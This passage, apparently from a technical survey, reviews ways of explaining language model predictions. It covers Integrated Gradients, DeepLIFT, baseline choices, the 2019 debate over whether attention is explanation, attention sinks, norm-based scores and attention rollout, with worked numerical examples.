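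The argument for the straight-line path is symmetry. If swapping two features never changes the function's output, and the two have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they should get equal scores. Among single-path methods, only the straight line always satisfies this. The Shapley value, which averages over several paths, also satisfies it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, notes that several different sets of axioms lead to Integrated Gradients, but that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms are reasons to prefer Integrated Gradients within that class, but they don't show that the way it divides credit matches what the network did.

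### DeepLIFT: one large step at each unit

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, needs no path. It replaces the derivative at each nonlinear unit with a finite slope, called a multiplier, based on how far the unit's input and output moved from their values at the baseline, or reference:

$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x} .$$

One backward pass then combines the multipliers the way backpropagation combines derivatives. In the saturated example, as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the value inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0. The ReLU's multiplier is $-1 / -2 = 0.5$, whereas its derivative at $x = 2$ is 0. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so the multiplier for $x$ is also 0.5. The score is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, which is the correct total and doesn't depend on a choice of $m$.

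The price is that the scores can depend on how someone wrote the network. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks with identical outputs for every input:

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big) .$$

At the input $(3, 1)$ with a reference of $(0, 0)$, both networks output 1. DeepLIFT scores the inputs 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network and 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, because it uses only the gradients of the overall function, which is the same for both networks. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls this property implementation invariance and says it is desirable because, without it, the scores may reflect the architecture as well as the function.

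DeepLIFT's rules also cover only linear layers and nonlinear units with a single input. An attention head multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the text, so DeepLIFT needs further rules for transformers to divide the credit between the weights and the vectors.

### What the real input is compared with

Complete scores add up to $f(e) - f(e')$, so they explain how the output differs between the input and the chosen baseline. If the baseline for the translation prompt is the same sentence with "white" in place of "black", every other token is identical in both inputs and scores zero, and "black" gets the entire difference. If the baseline is a row of padding tokens, "French" and "dog" can also get nonzero scores. Both maps are correct, but they measure differences from different baselines. To choose a baseline, Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that the analyst ask,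 "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero, so that the scores can be read as shares of the output itself. For an image classifier, this can be a black image. For text, they recommend zero vectors because, they argue, training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, though they acknowledge that a sequence of zero vectors isn't a valid input. The advice about a near-zero output assumes that the target is a probability. A log-probability near zero means near-certainty, and a logit of zero has no special meaning, so in a language model the scores nearly always account for the difference between the outputs for the actual input and the baseline.

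Later work questioned the zero vector as a baseline. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports no discernible pattern in its Integrated Gradients maps, attributes this to the zero baseline, and describes the choice of a better one as an open issue. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, raises a similar objection to using the padding token as a baseline. Training never gives the padding embedding a meaning, so it may happen to lie close to some words and far from others. He prefers the mask token, which models such as BERT learn during training as a stand-in for any word.

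His tests on film-review classifiers support this. He ran three models on three datasets, deleted the 20% of words with the highest scores and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. For Integrated Gradients, changing the baseline from padding to mask increased the fall by 0.11 to 0.35 across all nine combinations. Gradient × input has no baseline, and its results on this metric differed by at most 0.01 between the two sets of tests, so the gain from the mask token looks real here. On a second metric, which uses log-probabilities, the gradient × input results did differ, so something else in the setup must have changed too.

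Zero vectors may work nearly as well as the mask token. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared four baselines on a text classifier. The mask token did best in deletion tests, zeros came close behind, and padding and the average embedding did worst. Zeros did better than the mask token when judged by the classifier's output at the baseline, which is why the paper used them. Results levelled off at about 300 points.

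Models that generate text from left to right usually have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents having one as an advantage of its own model, a diffusion language model that learns to fill in masked positions and so has a trained representation of missing information. It argues that ordinary language models never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. It also claims that its model was trained on the whole line from mask to word, which seems too strong, since training that masks whole tokens covers only the ends of the line, not the blends between them.

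Liu and colleagues found that gradients in a language model are large near the zero baseline, where the inputs look least like text, so this part of the path dominates the integral. A likely reason is that the normalisation step in each layer divides a vector by its length, so a small change has more effect on a short vector than on a long one. In their example of political affiliation, integrated gradients gave high scores to early tokens and obscured "Columbia", which the plain gradient norm had picked out. They conclude that the method performs poorly for large language models, although the results on their own benchmark were less clear-cut. They also took the norm of each token's integrated gradient, which discards the sign, so the scores no longer satisfy completeness. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses importance scores to steer language and vision-language models, compared plain gradients,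 SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients and found Integrated Gradients the most reliable. These results may not hold for other models and uses.

An analyst who can't decide on a baseline may average over several, which changes the total as well as the individual scores. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) takes its baselines from the line itself, and the scores then add up to the output minus the average output at those baselines. If the baselines are spread evenly between 0 and 2 in the saturated example, the average output is 0.75 and the score falls from 1 to 0.25. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) produced eight versions of Integrated Gradients by combining two baselines, two step counts and two targets, so a published score is hard to interpret without its settings.

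### Points between embeddings match no real text

Every token has half its usual embedding at the midpoint between a zero baseline and the prompt about Rex. No word's embedding is half that of "black", and the model was not trained on sentences made of such vectors. The gradients there are correct derivatives of the network, but they describe its behaviour on inputs that no user could type.

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) bends the path to pass close to real words. The algorithm starts from the input word and picks an anchor among the nearest words in the embedding space. It keeps each coordinate of the anchor that lies between the input word and the baseline, and moves every other coordinate into that range. The adjusted vector becomes the next point on the path, and the search continues from the anchor. This keeps any coordinate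 from reversing direction along the path, which Sanyal and Ren consider necessary for approximating the integral. Enguehard disagrees, because the sum can also include steps in the reverse direction.

On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the average distance from a path point to the nearest real word fell from 0.34 to 0.23 on one set of reviews. Sanyal and Ren report that their method gave better deletion results than Integrated Gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The careful search for anchors seems to matter less than the idea suggests, because random anchors brought most of the gain on another set of reviews. There, replacing the most important words with padding changed the predicted class's log-probability by −0.45 for Integrated Gradients, −0.83 with anchors drawn at random from the vocabulary, and −0.88 for the best version.

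The usual check on the number of points, which is whether adding more shrinks the gap from completeness, also does not work on a curved path. More steps lead the search to new words and lengthen the path, so the gap grows. Sanyal and Ren instead insert midpoints between neighbouring points. Three rounds of this cut the gap from 4.9% to 1.9%, but the deletion result became slightly worse, going from −1.26 to −1.18, so a more accurate total did not improve the ranking of words. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) uses a different curved path and reports better results than earlier methods on almost all metrics.

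Even if every point lies near a real word, the words at one step needn't form a sensible sentence. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) makes the same objection in genetics, where a discretized path can use a valid value for each gene variant and still pass through combinations that no one has observed. Enguehard's answer is to move one word at a time. Sequential Integrated Gradients keeps the rest of the sentence fixed and draws a separate line for each word, from the mask token to the word itself. Let $\bar{e}^{\,i}$ be the input with only token $i$ masked. Completeness then holds for each token separately:

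$$\text{score}_i = f(e) - f(\bar{e}^{\,i}) ,$$

apart from a final rescaling. The right-hand side is a leave-one-out score with masking in place of deletion. If an analyst wants one number per token, the integral is therefore an expensive way to compute something that a single extra run of the model gives exactly. The sequential version also gives both mentions of "black" in the prompt about Rex a score of zero, as leave-one-out scores do. Enguehard did not include plain masking in his comparison.

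Averaging his deletion results over the three models and three datasets gives the following falls in probability, where higher is better:

| Method | Padding baseline | Mask baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.086 | 0.085 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.044 | 0.100 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.194 | 0.386 |
| Discretized | 0.245 | 0.269 |
| Sequential | 0.393 | 0.413 |

The discretized version did better than the original in all nine combinations with padding as the baseline, but worse in all nine with the mask token. Enguehard takes this as evidence against the view that the gaps between word embeddings are the main problem. The choice of baseline affected Integrated Gradients more than either change of path did once the mask token was in use. He credits the sequential version's lead to sentences that keep their meaning, but a simpler explanation is that its score measures the effect of masking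 a word and the test measures the effect of removing words. The sequential version needs a full set of points for every word, so a sentence of 25 words takes 25 times as long as with Integrated Gradients. With 10 points per word, it still did slightly better than Integrated Gradients with 250 points, which takes the same amount of computation (0.37 against 0.35).

### What complete scores cannot reveal

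People often read a positive score as a sign that more of a feature would raise the output, and a score of zero as a sign that the feature makes no difference. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that neither inference is safe for a large class of methods. The reason is visible with one input, a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2. Compare three functions:

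$$\max(0,\ x - 1), \qquad \min(2x,\ 3 - x), \qquad 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x) .$$

All three functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives them the same score, 1. But near $x = 2$ the first rises, the second falls and the third is flat.

The theorem extends this to many inputs for methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a family of methods derived from the Shapley value, meet both requirements. The theorem also requires that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value and that the baseline places some weight outside the neighbourhood in question. Finally, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any of the local behaviours being compared with simple piecewise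 linear behaviour elsewhere, which moderately large ReLU networks can do.

Now suppose that a user looks only at the scores and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input, for instance that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Under these conditions, the rates of correct decisions satisfy

$$\text{true negative rate} \le 1 - \text{true positive rate} ,$$

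where each rate is the worst case over all models that fit the hypothesis. A coin flip achieves equality, so no rule for reading the scores can guarantee anything better. The proof builds pairs of models, like the functions above, that behave differently near the input and differ far from it in just the way needed to make their scores equal.

This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable on trained networks than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They used each method's scores to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input,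 did much better on some of the tabular data but not on images. They did not test language models, so how often the scores are misleading there still has to be measured.

The theorem does not rule out answering some narrower questions. The plain gradient always gives the right answer about whether a sufficiently small change in a feature has an appreciable effect. Complete and linear methods still cannot guarantee a correct answer, because their scores also depend on the model's behaviour far from the input. The gradient's guarantee is of little use for text, since a tiny change to an embedding rarely produces another word's embedding.

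Measuring the effect of larger changes requires running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough evaluations can detect whether a feature matters within a chosen range, if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. For ten features, they estimate that the general procedure needs roughly 20,000 evaluations to detect a 1% change in the output with over 90% sensitivity. A specific question about a prompt can take far fewer. To find out whether the model would still write "noir" if the dog were white, the analyst can change the word and run the model once.

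## Attention weights as importance scores

Reading attention weights requires no backward pass, though storing them for a long text takes a lot of memory. To explain why the model wrote "noir", the analyst looks at the row of weights for the position that predicts it, which is the last position of the prefix and holds "est". This row has one entry for every token in the prefix. The row for "noir" itself belongs to the next decoding step and shows which tokens the model attended to when it predicted the full stop.

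Every head in every layer has such a row. The Llama 3.1 models that Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examine in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* have between 1,024 and 16,128 heads, so the analyst must either choose some of them or average. The plainest score for token $j$ at the last position $n$ averages over all $L$ layers and the $H$ heads in each:

$$\text{score}_j = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{nj}^{(l,h)} .$$

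These scores add up to 1 and are never negative, so they can't show that a word counted against the output.

### From word alignments to stacks of heads

The habit of treating attention as importance comes from machine translation. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) built a translator in which two recurrent networks process the English sentence, one forwards and one backwards, and produce a vector $h_j$ for each word. Before the decoder generates French word $i$, a small network compares the decoder's current state with each $h_j$, and a softmax turns the results into weights $\alpha_{ij}$. The decoder then receives the weighted sum $c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$.

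Bahdanau and colleagues interpreted $\alpha_{ij}$ as the probability that French word $i$ translates English word $j$. They plotted the weights for four sentences and judged them by eye. Most of the weight lay along the diagonal, except where the two languages order their words differently. When the model translated "the man" as "l' homme", the weights for "l'" were spread over both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun.

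That model had only one attention layer, which produced one row of weights per French word, so no averaging was needed. The rows covered only the English sentence, so the French words already written received no weight, although they still influenced the output through the decoder's state. A bilingual reader could also check each row against a dictionary. A decoder-only transformer has dozens of self-attention layers, each row's weight is split between the prompt and the output so far, and for most heads nobody knows what the right row would look like.

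Even for aligning words in translation, attention was less reliable than it looked. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) cites translation systems in which the recurrent encoder had shifted information between words, so the attention weights were off by one word. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) cites a 2019 comparison by Ding, Xu and Koehn in which saliency methods, which include gradient scores, produced better word alignments than attention did.

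### What the reading takes for granted

A heat map colours the word at a position, but the attention head uses the vector at that position, which may no longer mainly represent that word. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this in BERT, a 12-layer model that processes text in both directions, on 408 texts averaging 58 tokens. They computed the norm of each hidden vector's gradient with respect to each input token, then converted the norms into shares. The median share of the token at the vector's own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. An equal split among 58 tokens would give 1.7%, so a word still counts for more at its own position than elsewhere. But in the last two layers, another token had the largest share at 30% of positions.

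Brunner and colleagues also found that for 93% of the final vectors, a linear map could pick out the original word from the words in the same text. A word can evidently remain identifiable from its vector even when most of the vector's content comes from other words. In the translation prompt, a late layer that attends to "black" may be collecting information about "dog" or "French" that earlier layers moved there.

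Treating attention weights as importance scores also assumes that a larger weight means a larger effect. This can fail because a head's output is a sum of value vectors multiplied by their weights, and very different weights can give the same sum. For example, if three tokens have the single-number values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.45, 0.1, 0.45) and (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) both give an output of 2, though the middle token looks negligible under the first set and decisive under the second. Brunner and colleagues prove that such alternatives generally exist when the text has at least two more tokens than the value vector has entries. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so the result applies to texts of at least 66 tokens.

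They propose "effective attention", which subtracts the part of a row of attention weights that cancels out in the sum. Both rows in the example then become (1/7, 2/7, 3/7). In BERT's middle layers, the token that separates sentences receives a lot of raw attention, but this peak disappears in the effective attention.

Researchers dispute how much the proof shows about explanation. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that it leaves out how the model computes the weights, and Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention weights are incorrect. Another row that gives the same output doesn't change which row the model used, but the example shows that an analyst can't determine from a weight alone how much a token affected the output.

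Averaging across heads also assumes that all heads matter equally. Brunner and colleagues cite two studies from 2019 which found that only a small number of BERT's heads had a relevant effect on its output. If so, the average mostly describes heads that made little difference. A later method, AT2, learns how much to count each head. Picking the head with the most sensible-looking map doesn't solve the problem, because it selects for plausibility rather than faithfulness.

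### The 2019 dispute

Three papers from 2019 tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, mostly using small text classifiers. In the typical model, a recurrent network processes the text in both directions, a single attention layer combines the network's hidden vectors into one, and a final layer predicts the class.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether attention weights show why a model made its prediction. They call weights that do this a faithful explanation. They expected faithful weights to agree with other measures of importance, and different weights to lead to different predictions. They tested this on binary classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

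Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged within each dataset or class, $\tau$ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and the effect of removing a word. On IMDB film reviews the values were about 0.37 and 0.30. Low values could come from noise, since a long text has many unimportant words whose ranking is arbitrary. Jain and Wallace reply that noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and removal, but $\tau$ for that pair was on average more than 0.2 higher than for attention and removal.

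When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, $\tau$ between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspect that the recurrent network lowers the correlation because it mixes information across words before attention is applied. But part of the rise follows from their setup. They held the attention weights fixed while computing gradients, and without mixing, the gradient can reach a word only through that word's own weight, so the gradient score contains the weight as a factor.

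Their other experiments changed the weights of trained models. In one negative review, "waste" had a high weight, as a reader might expect. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For the same review, the search moved the attention to "was", and the model's output stayed at 0.01, still clearly negative. The search succeeded on many texts in all the datasets. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words determine the classification and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

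Serrano and Smith applied a less demanding test. They ignored everything before the attention layer and asked only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering that layer by their effect on the decision. Their classifiers sorted Yahoo questions and IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews into five or ten classes. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and ran the final layer again.

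Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one. But in a recurrent model with attention over sentences, neither removal changed the decision for 84% to 90% of documents. Redundancy probably explains much of this, as with the two mentions of "black" in the prompt about Rex.

They therefore kept removing items, starting from the top of a ranking, until the model's decision changed. A better ranking should need fewer removals. Ranking by attention weight often beat a random order, but it did worse than ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In all 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. The test somewhat favours gradients, because it removes an item by turning down its weight, and gradients estimate the effect of doing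 that. In models without an encoder to mix information between words, attention did as well as gradients or better, which supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion about mixing.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set those weights directly, separately for each text, without changing the rest of the model. Nobody had shown that a trained model would produce them. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens whose vectors feed into a single output number, so it is unsurprising that many combinations of weights give the same number. A second explanation also doesn't refute the first, unless an explanation must be the only one possible.

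Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the models needed attention by fixing every weight at the same value. The F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB, but by less than 0.01 on the two news datasets. Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations came from one of these news datasets, and they are weak evidence against attention if the model could do without it. Wiegreffe and Pinter then retrained the models from eight random starting points. On the diabetes records without the diagnosis, the weights varied so much between runs that the large differences Jain and Wallace's search had found looked less remarkable.

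For a fairer test of alternative weights they trained a whole second model $a$ to imitate the first model $b$ while attending elsewhere, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b) .$$

The first term is the distance between the two models' predictions, the second rewards distance between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Training can produce a second model with similar predictions but different attention. On IMDB, its predictions differed from the first model's by 0.014 on average and its F1 score was slightly higher, while its attention diverged by 0.405 out of a maximum of 0.69. Hand-set weights could diverge much further for the same change in prediction, so the earlier experiment had exaggerated the effect.

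Finally, they gave the weights to a simpler classifier that looks at each word without its context, and compared the F1 scores:

| Weights given to the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anemia | SST reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
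| From the second model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple classifier on every dataset, and the second model's weights did much worse on all but one. The original weights clearly carry information about which words predict the label. But a word can help the simple classifier even if the recurrent model made its decision in some other way, so the table doesn't show that the weights are faithful.

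The two sides disagree more about what an explanation has to do than about the results. Jain and Wallace require an explanation to identify what was responsible for the output, and Serrano and Smith similarly require it to give the true reasons for the decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that a plausible explanation may be enough for some purposes, and that several can be valid at once. They agree that the alternative weights are a reason for caution for anyone seeking one faithful explanation. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both positions rest mainly on experiments.

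Those experiments covered a narrow range of models. Bastings and Filippova cite Vashishth and colleagues, who found that equal weights badly damaged a translation system but random ones hardly affected text classifiers. Most of the dispute was therefore about text classification, a task in which attention matters little. Bastings and Filippova also describe Pruthi and colleagues' method of training models to put little weight on chosen words while still relying on them. Brunner and colleagues report that this method also works on self-attention models, with very little loss of accuracy.

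### Why not score the input directly?

Bastings and Filippova thought the dispute had overlooked a simpler question, which was why researchers used attention when other methods were designed to measure how much each input word mattered to a prediction. That was usually what the papers wanted to measure, and their implied reader was a developer, who needs a faithful explanation more than a convincing one. Gradient, propagation and removal methods cover the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output. An attention weight describes only one point in that computation, where each vector may already combine information from several words. Researchers even judged attention by how well it matched gradients, which they could have used instead.

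Researchers who use attention weights usually defend them on the grounds that extracting them is easy and takes little compute. Bastings and Filippova reply that a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. This is true for the single predictions they had in mind, but explaining a long generated answer requires a backward pass for every token in it.

Their argument shows that input-level methods are suited to the right question, but the results can still be wrong. They endorse no particular method and acknowledge that some are unreliable. They also accept that attention may be useful for other purposes, such as studying what individual heads do.

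### Attention sinks

In current decoder models, attention weight averaged over all heads is largely concentrated on the first token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the name "attention sink" for tokens that receive much of the weight but carry little meaning. The first token is often a marker that begins every text, regardless of content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of the heads.

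Barbero and colleagues counted the heads in Llama 3.1 that give the first token more than 0.8 of their weight on average. Over 170 prompts, these made up 46% of the heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. In the largest model, the first token therefore gets at least 0.78 × 0.8, or about 62%, of the weight averaged over all heads and positions, which leaves at most about 38% for all the other tokens in the prompt and the answer so far.

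This weight carries very little information about the prompt. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes that in a model whose tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, no other token updates the first position. If a fixed marker stands there, its value vectors are the same for every prompt, so a head that attends to it gets no information about "black" or "French". Its value vectors can also be short. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the opening marker. In this head, the marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest. When the head attends to the marker, it adds almost nothing to the text's vectors, so it is effectively switched off.

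Attention sinks form because the softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when no token is useful to the head. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) tested this by training models of up to 1 billion parameters with a sigmoid in place of the softmax, which removed the constraint on the weights' sum, and no sinks appeared. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) kept the softmax but added a gate, a learned factor that can scale down a head's output. This eliminated sinks in models of 1 and 15 billion parameters. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8% when each head had its own gate, but only to 30.1% when the heads shared one.

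Barbero and colleagues argue that having so many idle heads might help a model keep its token vectors distinct. Each attention layer blends the vectors of different tokens, and in a deep model with a long text they could become too alike to tell apart. Idle heads slow this blending, so the theory predicts stronger sinks in models trained on longer texts. In small models of 120 million parameters, sinks were almost absent after training on stretches of 128 tokens and much more common after training on longer ones.

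They also changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread further through the model when they removed the opening marker. This evidence is weaker, because removing the marker can do other damage. In one of their own small models, trained with the marker always first, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The Gemma result may partly come from giving the model a kind of input it never saw in training.

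The blending theory addresses why idle heads are useful, so it is compatible with the softmax explanation, which addresses why they need somewhere to put their weight. Other proposals are still appearing. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) bases its argument on tasks that depend on a trigger, similar to what the apostrophe head does. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) looks for the cause in how the first token attends to itself rather than in the position encoding RoPE.

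Some researchers also doubt that sinks carry no information. According to an analysis cited in *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, the sink holds global information that shapes the output. But in a text model with a fixed opening marker, the marker's vector can't hold anything about the prompt. The amount of weight it receives can still matter, because more weight on the marker leaves less for the other tokens. Removing the marker can ruin the predictions, so it may well be the most important token by a removal test, but that result doesn't show which English word led to "noir".

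An analyst can leave out the first token and rescale the other weights, but the result depends on whether the rescaling comes before or after averaging across heads. Suppose one head gives the first token 0.98, "French" 0.018 and "black" 0.002, while another gives them 0.10, 0.09 and 0.81. Rescaling each head before averaging gives "French" and "black" 0.5 each, because the first head counts as much as the second despite putting almost all its weight on the first token. Averaging before rescaling gives 0.12 and 0.88, which is closer to what the heads contributed if their value vectors are similar in length.

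Other tokens can act as sinks too, and these are harder to remove. *Attention Sink in Transformers* defines a sink by the mismatch between high attention and low contribution, so a large weight on a comma could mark either a sink or a position where the model has gathered useful information. The analyst needs a separate measure of contribution to tell which. Gated models avoid most of the problem with the first token, but their attention weights are also an incomplete measure of importance. A head can put 0.9 of its weight on "black" while its gate is almost closed, and the attention map looks the same as if the gate were open.

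## Correcting attention for value vectors, depth and differences between heads

A head multiplies each attention weight by a vector before adding up the results, so a large weight on a short vector contributes little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure the product instead of the weight. Write $f(x_j)$ for the value vector of token $j$ after the head's output matrix has mapped it back to the full width of the model. The score is

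$$\text{score}_{ij} = \lVert a_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert_2 .$$

Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their transformed vectors have lengths 0.1, 2 and 1. Multiplying each weight by the corresponding length gives scores of 0.07, 0.4 and 0.1, so the token with the most attention scores lowest. For a layer with several heads, the analyst adds a token's weighted vectors from all heads before measuring the length, so opposite contributions cancel. In a gated model, the analyst can also apply the gate before measuring the length, so a token whose gate is nearly closed scores close to zero.

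### What vector lengths change

In BERT, the correction matters most for tokens that carry little meaning. Kobayashi and colleagues ran the model on 992 Wikipedia passages and compared attention weights with vector lengths. The rank correlation between the two was −0.69 for the separator token, so heads that attended to it more tended to give it shorter vectors. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. The separator, the opening token and punctuation got large weights, but their contributions were generally small. Common words also had shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with its vector length and 0.06 with its attention weight.

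Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the scores on word alignment, using a German–English translation transformer. In the best layer, aligning words by attention weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and aligning them by vector length gave 25.0%. Two dedicated alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. The best layer also had the longest average contribution, so an analyst could have found it without reference alignments.

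However, these results match each German word with the English word the decoder had just read in. Matching it instead with the word the decoder was about to produce gave best error rates of 47.7% for weights and 41.4% for lengths, and the layer with the longest contributions had an error rate of 83%. If the French example behaves the same way, the clearest alignment at the step that produces "noir" would point to "is", the source of "est", rather than to "black". Vector lengths describe what a head reads better than weights do, but what a head reads may not explain the next token.

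### Tracing attention through the layers

Vector lengths still describe one layer at a time. By the middle of the network, the vector at the position of "black" also contains information from other words, so a score for that position has to be divided among all the words that contributed to the vector. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) propose two ways to do this using only attention weights.

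Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. The share that travels along a path through the layers is the product of the weights on that path, and a token's score is the sum over all paths that lead back to it. Matrix multiplication does this in one go. If $A_l$ is the matrix of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over heads, then

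$$\hat{A}_l = 0.5\,A_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_L\,\hat{A}_{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}_1 .$$

The identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual connection, which carries each position's own vector upward unchanged.

Take a text of two tokens in a decoder. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row is (1, 0). Let the second token's row be (0.6, 0.4) in every layer. After mixing with the identity, the rows are (1, 0) and (0.3, 0.7). In the second layer, the first token's share of the second position is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.51$, and the second token keeps $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$. After $n$ layers the first token's share is

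$$1 - 0.7^n ,$$

which is 98.6% after 12 layers and more than 99.99% after 32.

This happens because of the causal mask. In each layer, every later position passes some of its share to earlier ones, while the first position keeps all of its share. With enough layers, rollout gives nearly all the credit to the first token regardless of the text. Attention sinks speed this up. If every position gave the first token 62% of its weight in each layer, the first token's share would exceed 97% after ten layers.

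Dropping the first token doesn't remove the bias. Suppose each of three tokens attends equally to itself and every token before it. After 12 layers, rollout from the third position gives the second token a score of 0.048 and the third 0.008, although the third position attended equally to all three tokens in every layer. Abnar and Zuidema warned that their methods would favour initial tokens in a decoder and recommended first normalising by the number of positions each token can attend to. They ran their experiments on encoders, which have no causal mask.

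*AtMan* (2023) tested rollout on a generative decoder that takes images and text. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own perturbation method. On images, rollout's maps had large artifacts at the last two patches. *AtMan* tentatively attributes these to the causal mask, but a bias toward the start of the input would not produce artifacts at the end. Like raw attention, rollout also ignores the output distribution.

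Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, treats the weights as capacities of pipes and computes the largest amount that could flow from a position to each input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the two-token example, the flow to the first token rises with depth from 0.3 to 0.6, 0.9 and then 1.0, where it stays. The flow to the second token is 0.7 at any depth, so the method still registers that token in a deep model. However, the computation required grows with $L^2 n^4$ for $L$ layers and $n$ tokens, compared with $L n^2$ for rollout. For 32 layers and 1,000 tokens, those terms are about $10^{15}$ and $3 \times 10^{7}$. *AtMan* left flow out of its comparison because it required too much computation for large language models.

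In Abnar and Zuidema's main test, a six-layer encoder predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and correlated the effect on the prediction with the attention scores. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But raw attention in the first layer already reached 0.69, so most of the gain was available without tracing attention through the layers. They also compared the scores with gradients on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, where no method's correlation exceeded 0.14.

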